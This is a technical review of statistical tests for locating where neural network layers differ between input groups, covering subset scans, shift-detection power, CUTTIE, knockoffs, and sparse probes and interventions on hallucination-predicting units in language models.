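In three successive scans of two-sided p-values on layer 24, the first scan had a precision of 0.813 and a recall of 0.267, but the combined results had a precision of only 0.149. We can calculate from the combined results that the second scan had a precision of about 0.12 and the third about 0.08. These later scans were little better than random flagging, since roughly 8% and 7% of the sentences still in the test set, respectively, were false.

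The first scan's recall hardly changed with the share of false sentences. It was 0.267 when 10% were false, 0.256 at 20% and 0.254 at 50%. The scan's precision was 1.0 at the two higher shares. This suggests that about a quarter of the false sentences have a distinctive activation pattern that the others lack. The pattern might come from something other than falsehood, such as shared wording, so it would be useful to know which sentences have it.

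On StereoSet, a collection of stereotyped statements and unrelated sentences, the scan failed when anomalies were rare. With OPT's layer 24 and 400 test sentences, it had a precision of 0.878 and a recall of 0.930 when half the sentences were stereotypes. When only 10% were, its precision was 0.097, no better than chance. The false positive rate rose from 13% to 39%, a much larger increase than in the PGGAN layer. If it had stayed at 13%, precision would have fallen only to about 0.44.

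### Personas in Llama 3

More recent models have given higher scores, but on an easier mix of inputs. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) studied statements that fit or don't fit 14 personas, such as "politically liberal", "utilitarian" and "extraverted". A language model wrote and labelled the statements. Each persona had at least 300 statements of each kind.

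The study first compared the layers of Llama3-8B-Instruct, Granite-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, each of which has 32 layers of 4,096 units. It projected the last token's activations onto principal components and measured how far apart the two kinds of statement were. They were farthest apart in the last third of the layers, and Llama 3's final layer had the clearest separation overall. The study then ran scans only on Llama 3, mainly on that layer.

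The scans performed three kinds of comparison, with 100 runs on 200 random test statements for each.

| Comparison | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that fit a persona, against statements that don't | 0.768–1.000 | 0.757–0.998 |
| One persona, against others on the same topic | 0.419–0.974 | 0.500–0.981 |
| One topic, against the other two topics | 0.885–0.996 | 0.842–0.951 |

Distinguishing personas within a topic was the hardest. Agreeableness had a precision of 0.419 against the other personality traits, although the scan separated agreeable from disagreeable statements almost perfectly. Precision and recall also depended on layer depth. For agreeableness, they were 0.507 and 0.247 in layer 1, and 0.997 and 0.998 in the final layer.

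Precision depends on the share of test statements that fit the persona. In the first comparison, two standard outlier detectors had a recall close to 1 and a precision of about 0.5 on the five personality traits. They must have flagged almost everything, so about half of the test statements fitted the persona. If only 10% had fitted, with the same recall and false positive rate, precision would have been about 0.66 for extraversion instead of 0.946, and 0.27 for deontology (an ethics of duties and rules) instead of 0.768. The PGGAN and StereoSet results suggest that the real decline would be steeper.

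Cintas and colleagues also compared the scan with k-means clustering, which divides the statements into two groups without using a reference set. For agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, k-means had an average precision and recall of about 0.83, with standard deviations of about 0.37. Five perfect results and one zero would give almost exactly these figures, so k-means probably found the right groups nearly every time but sometimes swapped their labels. If so, the statements for these traits form two clusters so distinct that a search over units is unnecessary. The scan had a clearer advantage on extraversion (precision of 0.946, compared with 0.774 for k-means) and neuroticism (0.954, compared with 0.626).

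The wording of the statements could also make the task easier. For example, "It is important to have new experiences" fits openness, while a statement that begins "I don't appreciate ideas" doesn't. A method could separate many such pairs by detecting negation or negative words, without any information about personality.

### Joint tests do not always win

The scanning studies measure AUC or precision, so they can't show how the power of group-level tests compares with that of separate tests. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) measured power directly, by counting how often each test rejected the null at the 0.05 level on altered images. The images came from two collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. The alterations included noise, rotation, adversarial changes and removing images of one class, and affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images.

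One approach tested each dimension separately with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and a Bonferroni correction. This test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so it can detect changes in spread and shape as well as in the mean. The second approach used MMD, and the third trained a neural network to distinguish altered from original sets, then applied a binomial test to its accuracy.

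The table shows the average power of the first two tests on two of the several image representations used: the 10 output probabilities of an image classifier and the 32 outputs of an untrained autoencoder's encoder.

| Test images | Separate tests, classifier outputs | MMD, classifier outputs | Separate tests, encoder | MMD, encoder | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
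| 100 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

With 50 or more images, the best combination was separate tests on the classifier's outputs. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests did about as well as MMD despite the heavy correction. But the ranking depends on the representation. On the encoder's outputs, which are more like a hidden layer, MMD had more power at every sample size in the table.

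The results also don't extend directly to large layers. The Bonferroni cut-off is 0.005 for 10 dimensions, but about 0.00001 for 4,096 units. The stricter cut-off makes separate tests weaker when many units shift slightly, although MMD also loses power as the number of units grows. The averages come from only five random splits of the data for each alteration, so small differences are unreliable.

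Both approaches had much less power when fewer of the images were altered. With 1,000 images, separate tests on the classifier's outputs had a power of 0.84 when all the images were altered and 0.54 when 10% were. For MMD on the encoder's outputs, the figures were 0.78 and 0.44. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection might be more suitable when only 10% of the inputs are anomalous.

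A later study, *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024), found that a trained classifier can be the best option when there is plenty of data. It used 130,486 retinal images and simulated changes in the patients or the image quality. With 1,000 training images and 500 test images, all at the same low resolution, a classifier test detected a change in quality 98% of the time, compared with 42% for MMD with a learned kernel. Separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests matched the classifier at detecting a change in the share of patients with other diseases, even with only 100 test images.

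The classifier was the weakest method in the 2018 comparison, where it had only half of a small sample to train on. Koch and colleagues gave it much more training data, but it still needed 30,000 images to detect a change in the patients' sex 79% of the time. Power also depended on the classifier's architecture. On full-resolution images, replacing the 50-layer network with one of four convolutional layers reduced the power to detect the change in quality from 1.00 to 0.18. These classifiers learned their own features from images, so their results are only a loose guide to how a linear probe would perform on fixed activations.

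High power can also come from differences that don't affect the network's output. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* with two networks that classify chest X-rays. The last layer computes its outputs as Wh + b, where h contains 1,024 hidden activations. Adding a vector δ to h leaves the outputs unchanged if Wδ = 0. With only five outputs, the vectors that satisfy this condition form a subspace of at least 1,019 dimensions.

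The researchers shifted the activations along such directions, at three strengths in each network. MMD detected all six shifts in the hidden activations and none in the outputs. When they altered the images instead, for example by blurring or rotating them, the detection rates were 97% for hidden activations and 52% for outputs. The hidden-layer statistics predicted the loss of accuracy in the output probabilities no better than a simple baseline. Someone studying what a layer represents may want to detect such differences, but detecting them doesn't show that the network uses them.

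### Missing comparisons

None of these studies runs all four of a subset scan, a linear probe, corrected single-unit tests and a direct test such as MMD on the same activations. The study of false sentences used a four-layer neural network as its classifier rather than a linear probe, and the persona study compared the scan only with outlier detectors and clustering. It is therefore unclear how much precision researchers lose by using a scan instead of a probe when labels are available, or how much they gain by searching for a subset of units instead of using the whole layer.

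A useful baseline would count the extreme activations in each sentence and flag the sentences with the most. It uses the same reference set as a scan but doesn't search over units. For whole test sets, the corresponding baseline is the average of the individual scores. Each method should flag the same number of inputs, so that a difference in precision isn't just due to a stricter threshold.

The two language-model studies measure precision and recall rather than power. Because a scan always returns a subset, their results apply to test sets that the researcher already knows to contain anomalies. Measuring power would require calibrating the scans on clean test sets.

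These scanning studies also don't test anomaly shares below 10%, although many of the anomalies researchers want to find are rarer than that. If only 1% of the images were generated and the PGGAN scan kept its recall of 0.90 and false positive rate of 5.6%, its precision would be only 0.14.

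## Identifying which units carry the difference

Rejecting the null hypothesis for a set of units is evidence that the groups differ somewhere in the set. A shift in one unit among many can cause a rejection. In the two-unit example with reversed correlations, neither unit on its own differs between the groups.

A subset scan returns a list of units, but calibrating its highest score on clean data only limits false alarms about the test set and gives no guarantee about the listed units. Suppose again that false sentences affect 20 of 768 independent units, and that each affected unit has a 30% chance of a p-value at or below 0.05. If the scan correctly picks out 80 false sentences, the set of units with the highest Berk–Jones score at that threshold will still contain the 20 affected units and usually no more than one or two others.

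With only 20 false sentences, the highest-scoring set will contain about 220 units, of which about 200 will be unaffected, so the precision over units is only about 9%. An unaffected unit joins the set if it has small p-values on at least two of the 20 sentences, and 26% of unaffected units do by chance. The score is still far higher than it would be if no unit were affected (about 230 instead of 145), so the sentences really are unusual.

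### Differing, informing and being used

A researcher who says that a unit carries the difference between true and false sentences could mean any of these:

- The unit's activations differ between the groups.
- The unit carries information about the group that the other units lack.
- The network uses the unit to produce its output.

A unit can differ between the groups, add information that other units lack, or be used by the network, and none of these properties implies the others. Suppose unit 1 is higher on false sentences and unit 2 is an exact copy of it. Both units differ between the groups, but neither adds information to the other. Now suppose unit 1 is the sum of a signal and some noise, and unit 3 contains only the noise. Unit 3 has the same distribution on true and false sentences, yet it adds information, because subtracting it from unit 1 leaves a cleaner signal. Whether the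 network uses any of these units depends on the later layers, which may not use a unit even if it is very informative to a probe.

The single-unit tests described earlier can only show that a unit's activations differ between groups. To show that the unit adds information beyond what the other units provide, a test must take those units into account.

### CUTTIE: testing from the whole layer downwards

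*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* introduced such a test, CUTTIE, in October 2026. CUTTIE groups the units using one sample of inputs and computes the p-values on a second, which must be independent of both the first sample and the network's training data.

1. Remove any unit whose score, such as its activation, never varies in the grouping sample.
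2. Define the distance between two units as 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is the correlation between their activations.
3. Repeatedly join the two closest clusters until the whole layer forms one tree. The distance between two clusters is the distance between their least correlated units, so small clusters contain only strongly correlated units.
4. On the second sample, test whether the whole layer carries information about the target.
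5. If that test rejects, test each of the two branches for information beyond the rest of the layer. Continue downwards, but only below clusters that the test has rejected.

For a cluster C in a layer of M units, the procedure multiplies the p-value by M/|C|, where |C| is the number of units in the cluster, and rejects if the result is at most α. With 32 units and α = 0.05, the unadjusted p-value must be at most 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.0125 for a cluster of eight, and about 0.0016 for a single unit. The single-unit threshold is the same as the Bonferroni cut-off, so the tree doesn't make single units easier to detect, but it can find a cluster whose units are too similar to separate. For example, if a layer has ten copies of an informative unit, no copy adds information beyond the other nine, but the cluster of ten adds information beyond the rest of the layer.

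The multiplication keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α. The clusters that truly add no information, and aren't part of a larger cluster that adds none, don't overlap, because clusters in a tree are either nested or separate. Their sizes therefore add up to at most M. To make any false rejection, the procedure must first reject one of these clusters. Each is rejected with probability at most α|C|/M, so the probability of any false rejection is at most α. The argument holds however the units are correlated, provided each p-value is valid and the tree doesn't depend on the inputs used for testing.

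### The generalised covariance measure

For each cluster, CUTTIE uses a test that Shah and Peters published in 2020. With one unit in the cluster and one numerical target, it works as follows:

1. Predict the target from the units outside the cluster, and record the error for each input.
2. Predict the unit's activation from the same outside units, and record those errors too.
3. Multiply the two errors for each input to get Rᵢ.
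4. Compare √n × (mean of R) / (standard deviation of R) with a standard normal distribution.

For example, suppose the target is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.5 with x₁ but no further connection to the target. With enough inputs, an ordinary test will show that x₂ correlates with the target. If we predict the target and x₂ from x₁, the errors are the noise and x₂ − 0.5x₁. The product of these errors averages zero, so x₂ adds nothing to the prediction of the target once we know x₁.

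For a larger cluster or several targets, the test computes this statistic for each unit-target pair and takes the largest absolute value. It then compares this maximum with the maxima of random draws from a normal distribution with the same correlations. The test works best when a few units carry most of the information.

Shah and Peters also proved that, for continuous data, no test of this kind can be valid for every distribution and still have any power. Their own test relies on sufficiently accurate predictions. If the predictions capture only part of x₁'s effect, the rest remains in both errors, and x₂ will wrongly appear to add information.

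The test also detects only information that changes the average of R. For the whole layer, there are no outside units, so the best predictions are the averages. With two groups, the test then compares each unit's group means. It therefore has no useful power in the two-unit example with reversed correlations, so the search will usually end at the top of the tree.

### Results on simulated and real DNA

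The simulation used random DNA sequences and 32 short patterns, each inserted into 30% of the sequences. Each of the 32 units detected one pattern. Half of the patterns affected four numerical targets and the other half had no effect. The number of sequences ranged from 200 to 4,000, with 200 replications for each setting. Each replication used half of the sequences to build the tree and half for the tests.

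CUTTIE's family-wise error rate stayed close to 5% in every scenario. When the patterns were independent, its power approached 100% with 2,000 or more sequences. When eight of the irrelevant patterns had a correlation of 0.5 with relevant ones, single-unit tests that ignored the other units had an error rate approaching 100%, even with a Bonferroni correction. The tests' rejections for irrelevant units are errors only if we take them to mean that the units add information, since those units' activations were related to the targets.

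When pairs of relevant patterns had a correlation of 0.9, CUTTIE found a cluster within almost every pair at all sample sizes. Testing each unit given all the others, without a tree, needed at least 2,000 sequences to do the same.

The simulated network used only eight of the 16 relevant units, along with eight irrelevant ones. When the researchers ran CUTTIE on activations, it detected relevant units whether or not the network used them. They also ran it on relevance scores, which measure how much each unit contributes to a particular output. In the basic scenario, this version detected only the relevant units that the network used.

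In the scenario with correlated irrelevant patterns, however, the relevance version also selected four irrelevant units when there were at least 2,000 sequences. Each was correlated with a relevant unit that the network didn't use. The procedure had removed these unused units because they had no relevance. Since the information a unit adds depends on which other units are in the comparison, the irrelevant units were selected as the best remaining source of the unused units' information.

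This simulation is a favourable test because it has few units and simple linear effects. The researchers also applied CUTTIE to a trained network that predicts how accessible stretches of zebrafish DNA are in 12 cell types. CUTTIE used relevance scores to select 112 of 352 units across five layers, with a family-wise error rate of at most 2.5% across all five. The selected first-layer units responded to patterns that match known binding sites of regulatory proteins, such as GATA2 in the endoderm. The network had received no information about these sites in training, so the match is useful independent evidence. This evidence would be stronger if the 240 unselected units matched known sites less often.

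The evaluation used 18,000 stretches of DNA chosen because their accessibility was highly specific to one cell type, so the results may not apply to ordinary stretches. The paper also states that an unselected unit may still be informative, that strongly correlated units may be detectable only as a cluster, and that a selected unit's pattern doesn't necessarily cause the differences between cells. The researchers have tested CUTTIE only on DNA models, and the predictions the test relies on would be much harder to make for a language-model layer with thousands of units.

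### Knockoffs

CUTTIE controls the family-wise error rate, while knockoffs control the less strict false discovery rate. *NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022) used knockoffs to look for the units behind an image classifier's predictions.

A knockoff is an artificial column of activations that imitates one unit's real column. It has the same statistical relationships with the other units, but the researcher generates it without using the target. The researcher then fits a model to the real and artificial columns together and computes, for each unit,

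W = importance of the real column − importance of the artificial column.

If a unit adds no information about the target, its real and artificial columns are interchangeable, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of units with W ≤ −t is therefore an estimate of how many uninformative units have W ≥ t. The procedure finds the smallest t for which

(1 + number of units with W ≤ −t) / (number of units with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

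and selects the units with W ≥ t. If 50 units are at or above t and four are at or below −t, the ratio is 5/50, which just meets a target of q = 0.1. Because of the 1 in the numerator, the procedure must select at least ten units at this target or none at all. It can't identify a set of three.

The guarantee holds for any relationship between the activations and the target, but only if the joint distribution of the activations is known. For a real network, researchers have to estimate that distribution. Vu and colleagues cite earlier experiments on other kinds of data, in which using a rough estimate of the covariance rarely made the error rate exceed its limit and reduced power by about 20%.

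The guaranteed precision over units was set at 0.90–0.98 for a small network that classifies digits, but at only 0.4–0.8 for a larger image classifier. At 0.4, up to 60% of the selected units could be wrong on average. The procedure was also run 50 times to get more stable results, and the guarantee for one run doesn't automatically cover the combined results.

The target in this study was the network's own output for a class. In a network where each layer receives only the previous layer's activations, a layer's activations determine the output. A unit that adds information about the output beyond the rest of its layer must therefore affect the output for some inputs. A unit can also affect the output without adding information, as when the network uses two identical units. When the target is a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true, a unit can add information about the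 target without affecting the output.

Enkhbayar applied knockoffs to sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. With q = 0.1, the procedure selected 129 of the 512 most active features. If the guarantee held, we would expect no more than about 13 of these to be wrong. But Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution, so they would almost never be exactly zero. Autoencoder features often are, and one of the selected features was active for only 5% of the inputs. A normal knockoff isn't interchangeable with such a feature.

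Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of features represent noise or spurious correlations. That doesn't follow, because the procedure can miss informative features, particularly when they are strongly correlated.

### Sparse probes and hallucination units

A sparse probe also produces a short list of units, but without any guarantee about errors. It is a logistic regression whose loss includes the penalty λ × (sum of the absolute weights), which makes most of the weights exactly zero. If two units are identical, the loss is the same whether one unit gets the whole weight or the two share it, so the choice is arbitrary. If they are only nearly identical, small changes in the data can determine which one the probe selects.

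In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a sparse probe to look for units that predict hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. They asked language models each trivia question ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They measured how much each unit contributed to its layer's output while the model was producing the answer. They then trained the probe on these contributions and called the units with positive weights H-neurons.

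In each of six models, fewer than one unit in 2,000 met this criterion. In Llama-3.1-8B the share was about 0.002%, or roughly ten units. On new trivia questions, probes on the selected units were right 70–84% of the time, compared with 56–68% for probes on the same number of random units. The probes on selected units also did better on biomedical questions. On questions about things that don't exist, the Llama-3.1-8B probe was right only 43% of the time, but the other five did better than probes on random units.

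These results show that a few units are enough to predict many hallucinations, but not that these particular units are necessary, because the random sets were just as small. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared selected and random sets of many sizes in four models that answered medical questions.

Sets of units chosen by how well each unit separated correct answers from hallucinations did better than random sets when they contained fewer than about 50 units. By about 300 units, random sets did equally well.

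Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that many units share the hallucination signal, but they pooled four sets of questions on which the models had very different error rates. Meditron-7B, for example, hallucinated on 74% of the questions in one set and 5% in another. We can use their counts to calculate the AUC of a method that predicts hallucination from the question's set alone.

| Model | Probe on activations | Knowing only the question set |
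|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.86 | 0.67 |

In the three medical models, the probes may therefore have worked largely by detecting the type of question, which a few hundred random units could easily reveal. The Llama result is better evidence of a widely shared hallucination signal.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether the selected units form a distinct set. It repeated the sparse-probe method on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of that model, with some changes to the labelling. The probes again predicted hallucinations, with AUCs from 0.61 to 0.97. But 19 of the 22 units selected in Gemma 3 4B across three question sets had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected unit.

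The selection was also unstable. When the researchers resampled the training data, the overlap between two selections (units in both divided by units in either) averaged 0.45–0.69. When they replaced the penalty with one on squared weights, which spreads weight across correlated units, at most a quarter of the original selection remained among the top-ranked units. No unit appeared in the selections for all three question sets. There is therefore good evidence that these units predict hallucination, but little evidence that they carry information the other units lack.

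The probes may also depend on the domain. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained sparse probes on six kinds of task in five models. The average AUC was 0.783 on the task used for training and 0.563 on the others. They conclude that hallucination involves different units in different domains.

Another explanation is that some of the tasks, such as moral judgements and finding vulnerabilities in code, have only a few possible answers, so a probe could predict errors in them by detecting which answer the model is about to give. If a model wrongly answers "yes" too often in one task and "no" too often in another, the same units will predict errors in the first and correct answers in the second. This could explain why one probe trained on code had an AUC of 0.21 on moral judgements. Probes transferred better between the three sets of open-ended questions that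 Cavus and colleagues used, with AUCs of 0.63–0.87.

### Changing the units

Researchers test whether a network uses the selected units by changing their activations and comparing the effect with that of changing random units. Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, trust misleading information, abandon correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the units promote excessive compliance, of which hallucination is one form.

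Experiments that measured factual answers found much smaller effects. The table shows the change, in percentage points, when researchers set the units to zero.

| Study | Outcome | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaddi and Vaddi, three models | Hallucination rate | +0.2 | About 0 |
| Cavus and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B | Accuracy | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| Cavus and colleagues, MedGemma 4B | Accuracy | −0.9 | +1.8 |

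Vaddi and Vaddi found a change, but it was not statistically significant. Cavus and colleagues found two drops in accuracy, both significant, but they calculated the p-values by comparing intervention on the selected units with no intervention, not with intervention on random units. In Gemma 3 4B, intervening on random units produced a drop more than half as large.

The drops are also the opposite of what we would expect if these units caused false answers. One possible reason is that Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong. If zeroing the units made a model less compliant, it might refuse more often, which would lower its accuracy even if it gave fewer false answers. Reporting false answers and refusals separately would test this.

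Vankadaru and colleagues steered the activations of selected units at the layer where their probe worked best. This changed the models' output slightly more than steering random units did, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. None of the 16 comparisons between targeted steering and controls was significant after correction. Some of these comparisons had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, so they could easily have missed an effect.

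The networks may still use the selected units despite these null results. If a network has several units with similar activations, the others may compensate when researchers change only a few. Zeroing can also be a poor test, as Antverg and Belinkov's experiments showed. A better experiment would change whole clusters of correlated units and compare the effects with those of changing random clusters of the same size and activity.

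Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) got a more positive result with a more careful selection method in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They studied references that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had made up or got partly wrong, and looked for units that predict errors in each field, such as the author or title. Their probe used the elastic net, which combines the absolute and squared penalties and tends to keep correlated units together. They also used stability selection, which repeats the fit on random subsamples and keeps the units selected often.

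Amplifying the selected units increased the number of errors, and suppressing them improved accuracy, while suppressing random units did not. This is good evidence that the model uses the selected units when it writes references. The result may not extend to other kinds of hallucination, because even within a reference, linear probes for errors in one field were close to chance on the other fields (AUC 0.46–0.59).
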